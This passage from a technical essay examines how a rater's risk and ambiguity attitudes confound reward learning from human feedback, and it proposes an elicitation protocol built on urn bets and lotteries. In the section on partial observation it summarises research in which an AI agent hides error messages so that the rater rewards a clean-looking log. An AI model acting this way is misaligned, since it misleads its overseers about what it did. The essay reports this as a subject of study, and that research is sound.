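The respondent's choices between sure amounts show how much the fitted reward depends on this assumption. Her utility rises by 0.5 from 0 to 25 and by another 0.5 from 25 to 100. If her errors depend on differences in utility, with β = 10, she chooses 25 over 0 and 100 over 25 each about 99.3 percent of the time, and a fitted reward would match her u. But suppose that, with the same preferences among lotteries, she occasionally misreads the amounts, so that her errors depend on differences in money. She might then choose 25 over 0 only 84 percent of the time and 100 over 25 still 99.3 percent of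 the time. The log-odds of these choices would be 1.67 and 5, so the fitted reward would be a straight line, and a system using it would value an even bet on 100 or 0 at 50.

Even when the assumption holds, the estimate depends on rare mistakes. A lead of 5 implies about seven mistakes in a thousand choices, and a lead of 7 implies about one, so a few careless clicks could change the apparent shape of her utility function.

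### Lotteries with stated odds

Estimates from choices between lotteries depend much less on the form of the noise. The developer can ask the respondent to choose between an even bet on 100 or 0 and various sure amounts, and find the amount at which she chooses each option half the time. As long as she picks the option she prefers more often than not, that amount is 25, whether her errors depend on utility or on money. The developer should vary which option comes first, because a habit of picking the first one would shift the halfway point.

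Skalse and colleagues proved that, in reward learning, preferences over lotteries of trajectories determine the return up to an added constant and a positive multiple. Von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem allows the same rescalings of u. The proof assumes that the rater ranks lotteries by expected return, so it does not cover the respondent's colleague, who weights a probability p as p². The rater must also believe the odds that the developer states.

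Such choices contain no information about φ, because φ does not affect how she values lotteries. Even if a reward fitted to them matched her u perfectly, a system that assumed even odds would still value the unknown bet at 25 instead of 21.76.

### A rival who gives the same answers

Suppose instead that the developer has only comparisons between sure amounts and bets on the unknown urn. If he assumes even odds and fits a power function, her price of 21.76 gives an exponent of 0.4545, because 0.2176^0.4545 = 0.5. The fitted model describes a different person, who is ambiguity-neutral and has utility (x/100)^0.4545.

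| Option | Respondent | Rival |
|---|---|---|
| Unknown urn, 100 or 0, either colour | 21.76 | 21.76 |
| Unknown urn, 40 or 0, either colour | 8.71 | 8.71 |
| Unknown urn, 100 or 25, either colour | 55.47 | 55.67 |
| Known 25 percent chance of 100 | 6.25 | 4.74 |
| Known 50 percent chance of 100 | 25 | 21.76 |
| Known 75 percent chance of 100 | 56.25 | 53.10 |

The respondent and the rival agree on every bet on the colour drawn from the unknown urn, as long as the lower prize is 0. When the odds are known, the system chooses as the rival would. It takes a sure 23 over an even bet, and a sure 55 over a 75 percent chance of 100, although the respondent would choose the bet both times.

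In principle, the developer could detect the error from the bet on 100 or 25, but for some people no bet on the colours would reveal it. One example is the earlier person who shares the respondent's utility function, thinks the urn holds only one colour and has an ambiguity index of about y^0.91. Like the respondent, he values the known even bet at 25, but he gives the same price as the rival for every bet on red or black, whatever the two prizes. Even with unlimited data on the colours, the developer could not tell an ambiguity-averse person from a neutral one.

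If the data cover only bets on red, a belief that black is more likely could also explain her price. Adding bets on black rules out that belief but not the rival explanation.

Lazzati and Metelli (2025) call the rewards that fit the feedback equally well the feasible set. Their paper, *Robustness in the Face of Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, proposes measuring how much performance a system can lose because the feedback does not determine which of these rewards is right. If the system only bets on the unknown urn, and a losing bet pays nothing, then confusing the respondent with the rival does no harm, because both make the same choices there. The system loses performance when it uses the fitted reward on bets with known odds.

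Adding lotteries with known odds lets the developer rule out risk aversion alone as the explanation for a respondent's choices. Suppose she takes a bet with known even odds over a sure 23 but refuses to bet on either colour when the odds are unknown. No reward function over outcomes fits all three choices, so the developer knows that she is ambiguity averse. He still cannot tell whether she strongly dislikes ambiguity or is very uncertain about the urn.

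### Ambiguous options with stated models

The developer can make that last distinction by telling the respondent what the models are, as experimenters do with urns. If she accepts them and the developer already knows u from lotteries, her price determines the exponent of φ, assuming φ is a power function.

The developer can also ask the respondent to compare two ambiguous options. Suppose one urn is 25 or 75 percent red and another is 10 or 90 percent red. The average chance of drawing red is one half for both urns, so an ambiguity-neutral rater who considers each urn's two possible compositions equally likely is indifferent and should choose each urn about half the time. The respondent values the bets at 21.76 and 16, so she prefers the first urn. Because both bets have the same prizes, the developer can observe this preference without knowing her utility function, and it immediately distinguishes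 her from the ambiguity-neutral rival.

If u and φ are power functions, the two prices determine both exponents without any lottery. That calculation depends entirely on the choice of formula, whereas a few lotteries would show the shape of u directly.

The table collects the results, assuming unlimited data and a rater who follows the smooth model.

| Feedback | What it identifies | Further assumptions | What remains open |
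|---|---|---|---|
| Sure outcomes, no mistakes | The order of the outcomes | None | The shape of u, φ and beliefs |
| Sure outcomes, Bradley–Terry mistakes | Differences in score | Scores match u only if errors depend on differences in utility | φ and beliefs |
| Lotteries with stated odds | u | She believes the odds and prefers the option she picks more often | φ and beliefs |
| Options with unstated odds | The value of each option to her | None | How u, φ and beliefs combine to produce that value |
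| Lotteries, plus unstated odds on both colours | u, and whether she is ambiguity averse | As for lotteries | Whether φ or her uncertainty produces the aversion |
| Lotteries, plus ambiguous options with stated models | u and φ | She adopts the stated models and weights, and enough spreads or a formula cover φ | Her beliefs when nobody states the models |

Comparisons of whole answers belong in the fourth row unless the answers state the odds. Most advice that a language model gives does not.

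### When the rater has mistaken beliefs

Reward learning can also confuse what a rater wants with what she believes will happen. *Choice Between Partial Trajectories* (Marklund and Van Roy, 2024) describes a robot looking for treasure on a grid, where each step carries a small penalty. A rater compares one step towards the left edge with two steps towards the treasure. If she wrongly believes that a robot leaving on the left reappears on the right, next to the treasure, she will prefer the step to the left. A learner that assumes her beliefs are correct can infer that she values the left edge itself.

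Their solution is to score a partial trajectory by its rewards so far plus V, the rater's own estimate of the rewards still to come:

score = r(step 1) + r(step 2) + … + V(final position).

V can be wrong. A step's reward counts whenever a trajectory includes that step, but V counts only where the trajectory stops, so comparing trajectories that stop in different places helps separate reward from V. In the example, the learner attributes her preference to a high V at the left edge and leaves r unchanged. Marklund and Van Roy prove that whenever r and V reproduce her choices between partial trajectories, the resulting reward also ranks lotteries over complete trajectories as she does.

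The proof assumes that some reward function represents the respondent's preferences over those lotteries, and that she judges a partial trajectory by the lottery she expects to follow it, using a single set of probabilities for how the world and the agent behave. She has no single set of probabilities for the unknown urn, so the theorem does not cover her. V could reflect her dislike of the urn by giving a low value to a ticket on either colour, but then nothing guarantees that the fitted reward is hers.

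The rater may also misjudge what the system can do. *A Descriptive and Normative Theory of Human Beliefs in RLHF* (Dandekar, Deshmukh and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a short road along a cliff, which is a good route only for a car that can drive it safely. In a simpler example, a safe move leads to a return of 0, and a risky move leads to a point where the agent either wins or loses the same amount. A rater who expects the agent to win more than half the time prefers the risky move. If she overestimates the agent, training on her preference produces a system that takes the risk and usually loses.

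In a study with human raters, Dandekar and colleagues found that changing people's beliefs about an agent's abilities significantly changed their preferences. They also proved a limit on how much a mismatch in beliefs can reduce performance. In their theory, the ideal belief reflects what the agent can achieve after training, which may fall well short of perfect performance.

Their belief-based model assumes that the rater has a single belief about the agent. Suppose the respondent thinks the agent wins either 25 or 75 percent of the time, with equal probability, and applies her φ to utilities scaled from 0 for losing to 1 for winning. She prefers the safe move because it is worth 0.5 to her and the risky move is worth 0.4665. A learner using the belief-based model would conclude that she expects the agent to lose more often than it wins, although her average estimate of its win rate is 50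 percent.

Knox and colleagues propose that raters judge decisions instead of results. Their regret model measures how far each action falls short of the best one available, given the odds. In their example, the risky action can win 11 or lose 10. A rater who judges decisions prefers it even when it happens to lose, but if the win is 9, she prefers the safe action. Her choices therefore show whether the win is worth more than 10, even if she never makes a mistake. Knox and colleagues prove that unlimited comparisons of this kind identify a reward with the same best policies as the true one. In their data from human raters, the regret model predicted preferences better than the standard model, which uses only the total reward in each stretch of behaviour.

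The regret model assumes that the rater can recognise the best action, which requires her to know the odds. Suppose she compares a safe action that yields 0 with a risky one that either wins 11 or loses 10. The true chance of winning is even, but she knows only that it is either 25 or 75 percent. On a scale where losing 10 is 0 and winning 11 is 1, the safe action is worth 10/21, or about 0.476, and the risky action is worth 0.4665 to her. She therefore prefers the safe action, and a learner that assumes even odds wrongly concludes that she values the win at less than 10. It would make this mistake for any win worth between 10 and about 11.4.

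### When the rater sees only part of what happened

A rater may also have to guess what the system did. In an example from *When Your AIs Deceive You* (Lang, Foote et al., 2024), an AI agent installs software and can hide error messages. The rater sees only the log. If the log shows no error, she forms a belief about what happened and judges the trajectory by its expected return under that belief.

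Lang and colleagues prove that when a human evaluator sees only part of what happens, standard RLHF rewards trajectories for how good they look to her. They also ask what a developer could learn from her comparisons if he knew her beliefs exactly. Suppose an empty log makes her think that a clean installation and a hidden failure are equally likely. A return of 10 for the clean installation and 0 for the hidden failure gives the empty log an expected return of 5, but so do returns of 5 and 5, or 0 and 10. If she never sees evidence that distinguishes the two cases, the developer cannot tell from her comparisons which pair of returns is correct.

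In general, the rater's choices cannot rule out a change to the returns if some reward function could produce it and it averages to zero under her beliefs for everything she might observe. When no such change exists, her choices determine the returns up to a constant, and small errors in the assumed beliefs cause only small errors in the returns. In four tests with a simulated rater, accounting for her beliefs led to the best policy in three cases where standard RLHF had failed.

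This approach could even work for the respondent, because it allows her beliefs about different options to be inconsistent. The developer could assume that she gives a bet on red a 46.65 percent chance of winning and a bet on black the same. Fitting a power function to her prices for bets that pay nothing if she loses would then give the correct exponent of 0.5. But 46.65 percent is her matching probability, so to know it he would already need to have measured her ambiguity attitude. If he assumed 50 percent instead, he would get the rival's utility function.

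### When the rater overlooks something

Even when all the information is in front of her, a rater may miss part of it. Xing (2026), in *Attention Limited Reward Learning*, writes the logarithm of the odds that she prefers A to B as

default + attention × (value of A − value of B).

The default covers habits such as favouring the first answer shown. Attention measures how easily the annotator notices the difference in value between two answers. A 50–50 split in her choices can therefore mean that the answers are equally good or that she didn't notice why one is better. The Bradley–Terry formula treats the answers as equally good in both cases.

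Suppose the respondent repeatedly chooses between a sure 23 and a bet on the unknown urn, but half the time overlooks that the mix is unknown. When she notices, she takes the 23. Otherwise, she assumes even odds and takes the bet. A reward model fitted to this 50–50 split would value the bet at 23, although it is worth 21.76 to her and a known even bet would be worth 25.

Uneven attention can also reverse a ranking. In Xing's example, the true values of A, B and C are 2, 1 and 0, but raters can see B's advantage over C much more easily than the other differences. They might prefer A to B 60 percent of the time, A to C 60 percent and B to C 88 percent. The majority is right about every pair, but with equal numbers of comparisons for each pair, the best-fitting Bradley–Terry scores are about 0.98 for A, 1.11 for B and 0 for C, which puts B first.

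These percentages cannot come from any single set of scores. A leads B by 0.4 and B leads C by 2, so A should lead C by 2.4, but it leads by only 0.4. Xing tested for such inconsistencies in 15,001 votes between 32 language models on Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare models' answers. The inconsistencies were larger than chance would explain (p = 0.008), although a single set of scores still fitted the votes closely. Inattention is only one possible cause, since the votes combine many people and prompts.

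Raters could pass this test without being neutral towards ambiguity. The respondent has one value for each option, so a single set of scores can represent her choices perfectly.

Xing proves that choices alone cannot separate values, attention and defaults, because any values can fit the data if the defaults are free to vary. Other measurements, such as response times, may help. In one experiment, 25 people judged which of two tilted bars was closer to a target angle. Their average response time fell from 2.2 seconds for ties to 1.4 seconds for the largest difference, while a single choice contained almost no information about the size of the difference. Response times might help distinguish a close comparison from one that the rater finds hard to see, though judging the angle of a bar is much simpler than judging advice.

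### When one model pools many raters

These results all concern one rater, but developers usually fit a single reward model to many raters. *The Sign Estimator* (Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias, 2025) shows that the pooled scores need not match the raters' average utility. In its example, 70 percent of people gain 1 from an option and the rest lose much more. If the loss is 10, the average utility is 0.7 − 3 = −2.3, but people still choose the option slightly more than half the time, so the fitted score is positive. This happens because one comparison gives little information about how strongly the minority objects.

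Ambiguity attitudes create the same difficulty. Suppose half the raters share the respondent's preferences and the other half share her utility function but are ambiguity neutral. Offered a sure 23 or a bet on the unknown urn, the first half take the 23 and the second half take the bet. The pooled choices split evenly, so a developer might wrongly conclude that every rater is indifferent and values the bet at 23.

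Aouad and colleagues propose a method that uses only which option the majority prefers in each pair. They prove that it ranks the options correctly by average utility if people's differences from the average are symmetric. In simulations with AI-generated versions of real people, it reduced disagreement with the population's true preferences from 12 to 8 percent.

Symmetry may be a poor assumption for ambiguous options. In Cubitt and colleagues' experiment in Tilburg, ambiguity aversion was more common than ambiguity seeking and stronger on average. Even when symmetry holds, ranking options by average utility does not show why people prefer one to another, so the developer still cannot tell how much of the average comes from dislike of unknown odds.

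## Collecting separable feedback and deciding how to use it

With unlimited data, a developer could identify a rater's u from lotteries, and then her φ from ambiguous options with stated models. But a rater answers perhaps a few hundred questions, makes mistakes, and often judges texts instead of sums of money, so the developer has to choose the questions carefully. Once he has estimated both attitudes, he has to decide whether the system should act on both.

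### A protocol in four stages

| Stage | Example question | What the answers inform |
|---|---|---|
| Sure outcomes | 25 or 36? | The order of the outcomes, and whether she is paying attention |
| Lotteries | An even chance of 100, or a sure 25? | u and the size of her errors |
| Ambiguous options with stated models | A bet on red from an urn that is 10 or 90 percent red, or a known 40 percent chance of the same prize? | φ and the size of her errors |
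| Held-out choices | A bet on red from an urn that is 5 or 95 percent red, or a known 40 percent chance of the same prize? | Nothing, because they only test the fitted model |

The stages are analysed in this order, but the rater should see the questions shuffled so that tiredness or practice does not affect one kind of question more than another. In the third-stage questions, she should bet on each colour equally often, which guards against mistaking a belief about the urn for an attitude to ambiguity.

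The developer fits the models without the held-out choices and then checks which model predicts those choices best. Suppose the example respondent makes errors of a typical size, with σ = 0.05 in the formula below. She should choose the known chance in the last row about 69 percent of the time. An ambiguity-neutral rater with errors of the same size should choose it 12 percent of the time, because this rater treats the urn as a 50 percent chance.

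### The joint likelihood

To fit everything at once, the developer needs the probability of each answer for any given u, φ and level of error. He can first put every option on the scale of u:

U(f) = φ⁻¹( E_μ[ φ( E_π[u(f)] ) ] ).

For a lottery, φ and φ⁻¹ cancel and U is the expected utility. The rater then chooses A over B with probability

P(A over B) = 1 / (1 + e^(−[U(A) − U(B)]/σ)).

Applying φ⁻¹ keeps σ on the same scale for both kinds of question. If u(x) = (x/100)^α and φ(y) = y^γ, there are three numbers to estimate, and the log-likelihood is

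log L(α, γ, σ) = Σ over lotteries of log P(her choice) + Σ over ambiguous options of log P(her choice).

The first sum depends on α and σ. The second depends on γ and σ, and also on α unless both options have the same two prizes, as they do in the third stage. Repeated questions help to estimate σ. The sure outcomes are left out because their effect on α would depend on how her errors arise.

*MAVRL* (Baur, Metz and colleagues, 2026) combines comparisons, demonstrations, ratings and emergency stops in the same way. Each kind of feedback has its own likelihood, and all the likelihoods depend on one hidden reward function, so the developer doesn't have to weight each kind by hand. The method has no φ, but the developer could add one to the likelihood for ambiguous options.

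The precision of the estimates depends heavily on which questions are asked. The table assumes the respondent's φ and σ = 0.05. Its last column gives the 95 percent margin of error for γ after 100 choices in which the known chance is close to her matching probability.

| Stated share of red | How often she prefers a known even bet | Margin of error for γ |
|---|---|---|
| 25 or 75 percent | 66% | ±0.3 |
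| 10 or 90 percent | 88% | ±0.1 |
| 0 or 100 percent | 99% | ±0.03 |

The true γ is 0.5, so 100 choices about the first urn are usually enough to distinguish her from an ambiguity-neutral rater, whose γ is 1. But the strength of her aversion remains uncertain, because the margin runs from about 0.2 to 0.8. Wider spreads work much better, although the developer then relies on the power formula to predict how she treats narrower ones.

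Lotteries need the same care. In *Sensitivity to Subjective Expected Utility Maximization*, Helzner (2026) simulated people who choose by a similar formula, with unknown beliefs and utilities. In theory, adding lotteries identifies the utilities. But replacing some of the uncertain options with lotteries, while keeping the total number of choices fixed, narrowed the range of plausible utilities by less than 1 percent. Helzner did not design the lotteries to be as informative as possible and leaves that to later work. He also notes that the smooth ambiguity model could replace expected utility in his method fairly easily, but maxmin could not, because taking the worst case creates kinks that his fitting procedure handles badly.

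Some lotteries cannot distinguish even very different raters. Buchanan and Foster (2026), in *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models*, cite a warning by the economists Jose Apesteguia and Miguel Ballester that adding random errors to expected utility can make risk aversion impossible to identify. For example, raters with α = 0.35 and α = 0.1 differ greatly in risk aversion, but if σ is 0.01 for both, each chooses a sure 36 over an even bet on 64 or 16 about 70 percent of the time. As α approaches zero, the utilities of 16, 36 and 64 all approach 1, so the options differ less in utility for the more risk-averse rater, who therefore makes more mistakes. An even bet on 100 or 0 avoids the problem because its two utilities stay at 1 and 0.

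Before recruiting anyone, the developer should simulate raters with known attitudes and check that his questions recover those attitudes. He can also practise on real answers from *An Anonymized Urn-Based Experimental Dataset on Decision-Making under Risk and Ambiguity* (2026), which contains choices and stakes from experiments based on Ellsberg's urns. The stakes can serve as rough measures of willingness to pay.

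### When outcomes are texts and odds are words

When outcomes are amounts of money, one exponent can describe u for every amount, but texts have no such formula. If there are a thousand possible answers, the developer can set the utilities of the best and worst, but the other 998 remain unknown. To estimate one of them, the developer can ask people what chance of getting the best answer, and otherwise the worst, would be as good as getting that answer for certain. A reward model can then extend the results to similar texts, with some error.

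Measuring φ is easier in one respect, because matching probabilities need only two prizes that the rater always ranks the same way. Two fixed texts can serve as the prizes. But the rater has to care which text she gets, and she may not care if she will never use it.

Odds stated in words cause more trouble. *How Unlikely Is "Unlikely"?* (2026) compares the percentages language models assign to such words with those from an earlier study of people. The percentages are close for most words, but for "possible" they are about 51 percent for the models and 37 percent for people. If the respondent reads "possible" as 37 percent, she values a "possible" win of 100 at 13.69. A developer who assumes 51 percent would estimate her relative risk aversion as 0.66 instead of 0.5.

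The percentages people assign to opposites, such as "likely" and "unlikely", are also further from adding up to 100 than the models' are. The wording could therefore mislead a developer who tests for ambiguity aversion by checking whether answers for an event and its opposite add up to 100. And since a word like "possible" has no agreed meaning, a rater may not be sure what odds she faces, in which case the option the developer intended as a lottery is ambiguous.

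Percentages or counts, such as "50 of 100 patients", avoid most of this. The developer can then write texts that separate a rater's possible reasons for preferring tablets to a disputed medical procedure. Suppose drug A cures only patients with a certain gene variant, and drug B cures only those without it. Some specialists think 25 percent of patients have the variant, and others think 75 percent do. A third drug has a known 50 percent chance of a cure, and the tablets reliably give partial relief.

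| Why she preferred the tablets | Known 50% or tablets | Drug A or known 50% | Drug B or known 50% |
|---|---|---|---|
| She values partial relief highly | Tablets | Either | Either |
| She dislikes the disagreement | Known 50% | Known 50% | Known 50% |
| She believes the 25 percent estimate | Known 50% | Known 50% | Drug B |

The table assumes that the raters in the last two rows would accept a known 50 percent chance. Drug B lets the rater bet against the variant, which she could not do with a single treatment. The texts should otherwise be as alike as possible, because if only the disputed drugs come with a paragraph about specialists, she may be reacting to the length or tone of the answer.

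### Willingness to pay

Whitfill and Slocum (2025), in *Beyond Ordinal Preferences*, propose asking raters how much they would pay to replace one answer with a better one. They point out that in ordinary comparisons, removing a spelling mistake and removing a dangerous medical error could each win nearly every time, so a developer couldn't tell from the data which to fix first. They also prove that no training method that uses only such comparisons can always find the model its developer would most prefer.

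Five raters stated prices for over 25,000 pairs of answers. Each judgment took roughly 6 to 10 percent longer than a plain comparison. In a test small enough for raters to compare whole models, training on prices selected a model the rater liked at least as much as the alternative in 90 percent of 401 cases, compared with 83 percent for training on comparisons. The raters did not actually pay, so the prices may be inflated, but dividing each rater's prices by the spread of those prices removes any proportional exaggeration.

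A price measures how much better an answer is, but not why it is better. The respondent prices a ticket for the known urn at 25 and one for the unknown urn at 21.76, so she would pay about 3.24 to exchange the unknown-urn ticket for the known-urn one. Someone with linear utility who values the tickets at 50 and 46.76 would pay the same.

Whitfill and Slocum's assumptions also rule out ambiguity aversion. Their theorem treats prompts like states of the world and a language model like an act, and it assumes that preferences over such acts satisfy the independence axiom, which Ellsberg's choices violate. They also assume that each dollar is worth the same to a rater, however much money she has. That may be reasonable for small payments for better answers, but the respondent's utility for money prizes is strongly curved.

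The method would still work well within the protocol. A developer who asks for prices for a sure outcome, a lottery and an ambiguous option, all with the same prizes, gets the certainty equivalents needed. Whitfill and Slocum suggest inferring ratings from choices between lotteries as future work.

### Risk-sensitive inverse reinforcement learning

Inverse reinforcement learning infers a reward function from a person's behaviour, usually by assuming that she maximises expected reward. *Risk-sensitive Inverse Reinforcement Learning via Semi- and Non-Parametric Methods* (Singh, Lacotte and colleagues, 2018) instead models her as judging an action by its worst expected cost over a set of probability distributions, which is estimated from her behaviour. In a test with ten people in a driving simulator, this approach predicted their driving better than a model that assumed they were risk-neutral.

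The learner estimates this set instead of assuming it. The set resembles the one in maxmin expected utility, but it doesn't necessarily describe what the person is unsure about. If the learner treats money as the reward, it will infer from the respondent's price of 25 for a known even bet that the lowest chance of winning in the set is 25 percent. She knows that the chance is 50 percent, so the set reflects her attitude to risk. Her price of 21.76 for the unknown urn would lower the minimum to 21.76 percent, which reflects her attitudes to both risk and ambiguity.

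The developer could detect the problem with a held-out lottery. The set correctly predicts that she values an even bet on 50 or 0 at 12.5. In this kind of model, adding 50 to both prizes adds exactly 50 to the value, so the set predicts 62.5 for an even bet on 100 or 50, but she values that bet at 72.86. To measure ambiguity attitude with such a set, the developer would first need to account for u, then compare the sets for known and unknown odds.

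### Raters who differ, and raters who are not people

Combining data from several raters can produce a model that fits none of them. Suppose two raters both think that an urn holds only one colour but have no idea which. One has linear utility and φ(y) = √y. The other has u(x) = √(x/100) and a linear φ. Both value a bet on this urn that pays 100 or 0 at 25. If a developer averages their exponents, u and φ each get an exponent of 0.75, and a rater with those exponents would value the bet at 29.2. A system that used these numbers would choose the bet over a sure 27, although both raters would prefer the sure 27.

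Dembo and colleagues analysed each subject separately because people's attitudes to ambiguity differ so much. A developer with few answers per rater can compromise with a hierarchical model, which estimates α, γ and σ for each rater but uses the other raters' answers to make those estimates less noisy. The developer still has to decide whose attitudes the system should follow, and its users may not resemble the raters.

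Developers also use language models as raters, and the models' attitudes may differ from people's. In *Sparks of Rationality*, Tak, Banayeeanzade and colleagues (2026) offered several open models a choice between betting on red from an urn with 25 red and 25 black balls and making the same bet on an urn of 50 balls in unstated proportions. Most of the models chose the known urn almost every time, which the researchers describe as far stronger ambiguity aversion than people typically show. One version of the Olmo model mostly followed the order in which the options appeared, which made it look neutral.

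These choices show a consistent preference, but it may not be large. The respondent would also choose the known urn every time if she never made mistakes, even though she gives up only 3.24 to avoid ambiguity. To measure the size of the models' preference, the researchers would need to lower the known chance of winning until a model switched urns. The models also bet only on red, so an assumption that the unknown urn holds fewer red balls would produce the same choices. The models tested included small ones, with 4 and 8 billion parameters, so larger ones may behave differently.

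The same study found that a small model, Qwen3-4B, chose almost exactly by expected value when the odds were known and it could reason before answering. If its preference for the known urn reflects ambiguity aversion, it is risk-neutral but strongly ambiguity-averse. A developer who mixed its labels with the respondent's would combine raters who differ in their attitudes to both risk and ambiguity.

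Other results on risk do not agree. Buchanan and Foster had twelve models choose between investments with stated average returns and spreads, and found that all twelve were risk averse to different degrees. Their models had to answer with a single token (a short unit of text), so they could not reason first, which may explain part of the difference. Adding a plainly worse third investment could also change how strongly a model preferred one of the original two. *Some Large Language Models Exhibit Consistent Risk Attitudes* (2026) reports that models' risk attitudes fall within a narrow part of the human range, so replacing people with models could remove much of the variation a developer would want to know about.

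Some evidence also suggests that larger models answer more like people. In *Behavioral Economics of AI*, Bini, Cong and colleagues (2026) asked older models six questions about preferences. Claude 3 Opus gave the typical human answer to four, the smaller Claude 3 Haiku to three, and the earlier Claude 2 to one. The researchers suggest that RLHF may partly explain this. If so, a model used as a rater may pass on attitudes it acquired from earlier human raters, whose attitudes to risk and ambiguity nobody had separated. Running the protocol on the model first would at least show which attitudes its labels contain.

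### Three ways to use the estimates

Once the developer has estimated u and φ, he could have the system maximise expected u and ignore φ, or maximise E_μ[φ(E_π[u])] using the rater's φ but the system's own models π and its weights μ on those models. He could also have it ask the rater whenever these two rules recommend different options.

Suppose the system must choose for the respondent between a sure 23 and a bet that yields either 100 or 0. The system has two equally weighted models of the chance of winning.

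| System's models | Value ignoring φ | Value using φ | Asking only on disagreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| 45 or 55 percent | 25 | 24.87 | Take the bet |
| 25 or 75 percent | 25 | 21.76 | Ask her |
| 10 or 90 percent | 25 | 16 | Ask her |

Ignoring φ is simple, but the system then takes the bet in every row, which respects her attitude to risk and overrides her dislike of unknown odds. Using φ makes the system more cautious when its models disagree. The system should use its own μ, because it may know something that she is unsure about. If it has good evidence that the chance is 45 or 55 percent, her φ gives it little reason to avoid the bet, even though she would have refused it based on her own information. The system must also keep the utility scale on which the developer measured φ.

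The second rule is closely related to distributionally robust optimisation (DRO), a family of methods for choosing actions that do well under many plausible distributions. *Data-Driven DRO and Economic Decision Theory* (2024) adapts the smooth ambiguity model to DRO as a less extreme alternative to planning for the worst case. In engineering, a concave φ can simply be a safeguard against errors in the data, but a system meant to act for a particular person needs a φ estimated from her choices.

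Asking her is the most respectful option, but it takes time. In the second row, the bet is worth 1.24 less than the sure 23 on one valuation and 2 more on the other, so a developer might set a minimum difference below which the system does not ask. The system should give her its evidence before asking. If she knew everything the system knew and the estimate of φ were exact, her answer would match the second rule and asking would add nothing. Asking is useful when the estimate is uncertain, when she knows something the system does not, or when she might reconsider after thinking about the choice.

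### Uncertainty about what she wants

The reward itself may also be uncertain. Suppose that after a few lotteries, the developer cannot tell whether the respondent's α is 0.5 or 0.4. An even bet on 100 or 0 is then worth either 25 or 17.68 to her. If the alternative is a sure 20, the developer cannot tell which she prefers, even though the odds are known. Asking her another question about lotteries would help resolve this, but opening an urn would not.

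Applying φ here would be a mistake, because she is not unsure about her own preferences in the way the system is. A system that penalised every kind of uncertainty with the same function would treat its own ignorance as caution on her part.

*Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) treats the reward as unknown, with a probability distribution based on the preference data. It argues that maximising the average estimate is not enough when the variance is large, and that in safety-critical settings the system should then act conservatively or ask for human review. Its example is a proposed network routing change that the system is not sure the operator would approve.

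Variance alone is a poor basis for deciding when to ask, though. If the respondent's alternative is a sure 15, the bet is better under both values of α, so the system can take it without asking, however much the two estimates differ. Adding 10 to every reward under one of the two estimates also raises the variance without changing which option is best under either estimate. The system should ask when different options are best under different plausible rewards and a wrong choice would lose enough to justify asking.

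### Should a system respect ambiguity aversion?

Choosing between the first two rules involves an old dispute about whether ambiguity aversion is a reasonable preference or a mistake. In *The Ambiguity Aversion Literature*, Al-Najjar and Weinstein (2009) argue that treating it as rational leads to absurd behaviour once people can learn and revise their plans.

A choice between two bets illustrates their argument. The respondent is shown an urn that holds 30 red balls and 60 others, which are either all black or all yellow, and she thinks both are equally likely. Someone draws a ball, and she chooses between a bet that pays 100 if it is black or yellow and one that pays 100 if it is red or yellow. Before she decides, she may find out for free whether the ball is yellow. Both bets win if it is, so she only has to choose between red and black if it isn't.

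| When she evaluates the bets | Black or yellow | Red or yellow |
|---|---|---|
| Before learning anything | 44.44 | 38.69 |
| After learning that the ball is not yellow | 14.06 | 21.76 |

At first she prefers the bet on black or yellow, which has a known two-thirds chance of winning. If she learns that the ball is not yellow and updates μ by Bayes' rule, she prefers red. Her preferences are dynamically inconsistent, meaning that she makes a plan and then wants to abandon it. If she foresees this, she knows that finding out whether the ball is yellow would leave her with the bet on red or yellow, which is worth 38.69 to her now. The bet on black or yellow is worth 44.44, so she would give up as much as 5.75 to avoid free information.

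She could avoid both problems by sticking to black. But once yellow is ruled out, the only reason to choose black is that it belonged to a good plan when yellow was still possible. Al-Najjar and Weinstein compare this to letting sunk costs affect a decision. They think people choose as Ellsberg expected because of a habit that works well in everyday life, where someone who offers a bet with unknown odds may know more than you do or may have rigged it. People carry that suspicion over to urns that nobody has tampered with.

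In his 2009 reply, *Two Out of Three Ain't Bad*, Marciano Siniscalchi accepts that such a person may refuse free information but denies that this is absurd. He separates the value of information from the value of commitment. If the respondent could commit to betting on black, learning the colour would not harm her. She avoids learning it only because she expects to change her mind, much as someone might avoid a shop where they expect to overspend.

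Gilboa and Marinacci (2013), in *Ambiguity and the Bayesian Paradigm*, question the standard that makes ambiguity aversion look irrational. Savage's axioms require a probability for every event but provide no method for choosing it. When the evidence does not support any particular probability, they argue, it can be more reasonable to admit this than to pick one and act on it. On their view, the respondent may have good reason to treat an untested urn differently from a fair coin.

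Siniscalchi's reply is more useful for a system than it may be for a person, because a developer can make a system commit to a plan. A system that uses φ should work out its whole plan in advance and follow it, instead of applying φ again after each new piece of information. Otherwise it could refuse free evidence, or even pay to avoid it, which would be dangerous in a medical adviser. The sunk-cost objection would still apply, because once yellow is ruled out, the system would bet on black even though the respondent, if asked then, would choose red.

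The developer can put Al-Najjar and Weinstein's explanation to the rater by telling her that whoever filled the urn did not know which colour she would choose. The developer can also show her Raiffa's argument that a coin flip between the colours gives her an even chance. If she then values the unknown bet at 25, her earlier caution was probably a habit that she does not endorse, and ignoring φ would serve her better. If she still values it at 21.76, the developer needs a stronger reason to override her than a theory she has heard and rejected. Where the system can bet on either colour, it can avoid the question by flipping the coin for her, which gives her a bet that she values at 25 under either rule, but this option is not available to a patient choosing a disputed treatment.
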